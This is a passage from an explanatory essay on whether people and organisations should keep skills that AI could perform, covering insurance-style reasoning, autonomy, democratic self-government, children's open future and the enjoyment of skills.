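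An organisation may reasonably pay more for a skill than its average value if the skill protects against a catastrophe, just as people buy fire insurance even though most will pay more in premiums than they claim. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, the average result weighted by probability. One alternative is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Taken literally, that rule could justify almost any expense to prevent a barely possible disaster. A more practical approach is to set a minimum, such as the number of patients a hospital must be able to treat safely during a month without AI, and find the cheapest way to meet it. That may be a backup system, trained staff or both.

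### Skills worth keeping even if the AI never fails

If an AI were always available and always right, *V* would be negative, because training people would cost money and their involvement could only add errors. Some philosophers think people would still have good reasons to keep certain skills.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a conference paper, asks why it seems harmless to use a pocket calculator but wrong to let a language model choose whom to date or write one's first academic essay. It argues that people should avoid losing skills that make them autonomous, meaning able to direct their own lives. These include the general ability to make informed decisions and the abilities communities need to govern themselves democratically. The paper adds capacities that it argues AI cannot simulate, such as moral thinking and value-based decisions.

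One of its arguments does depend on technology failing, in a scenario where an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy) destroys electronic equipment. Others are about unhealthy dependence and the value of autonomy itself. Someone who always follows a machine's advice on whom to date may end up with a better partner, but has had less say in their own life.

People have always relied on others for important decisions, and they don't lose their autonomy whenever they follow a doctor's advice. A person who uses AI to fill in tax forms may gain time for choices that matter more to them. Their autonomy probably depends on whether they can still decide what to delegate, understand the main alternatives and change their mind. That takes some general knowledge and practice at making decisions, but not the ability to do every task by hand.

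The claim about moral thinking is also weaker than the rest of the approach, because AI systems can already produce moral arguments and philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to moral thinking. But the case for autonomy doesn't depend on that claim, since people may have reason to work out their own values even if a machine could do it well.

The paper also appeals to a right to an open future, the idea that children should reach adulthood with important choices still available. This gives schools a stronger reason to teach writing without AI than employers have to make adults practise it, because an adult who stops writing knows roughly what they are giving up, while a child who never learns to write can't make that choice.

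In a democracy, the number of people who keep a skill also matters. One voter who lets an AI assess every political argument makes little difference to an election, but if most voters did so, whoever controlled the AI could gain great influence over public decisions, even if its answers were usually accurate. A few human experts would not solve that problem, because voters would still depend on someone else's judgement.

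People also keep skills because they enjoy them. For a sailor who likes finding a ship's position from the stars, practicing with a sextant for an evening is no burden and can even be a benefit. Enjoyment and pride may also help an employer keep its staff. Singh and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that learning and skill development strongly influence whether people take a job or leave it.

These reasons don't all justify the same policy. A love of navigation is a good reason for the sailor to practise, but not for a shipping company to make every officer do so. A hospital shouldn't accept more missed cancers so that its radiologists can enjoy reading scans without AI, though it could let them practise on old scans, where no patient is at risk.
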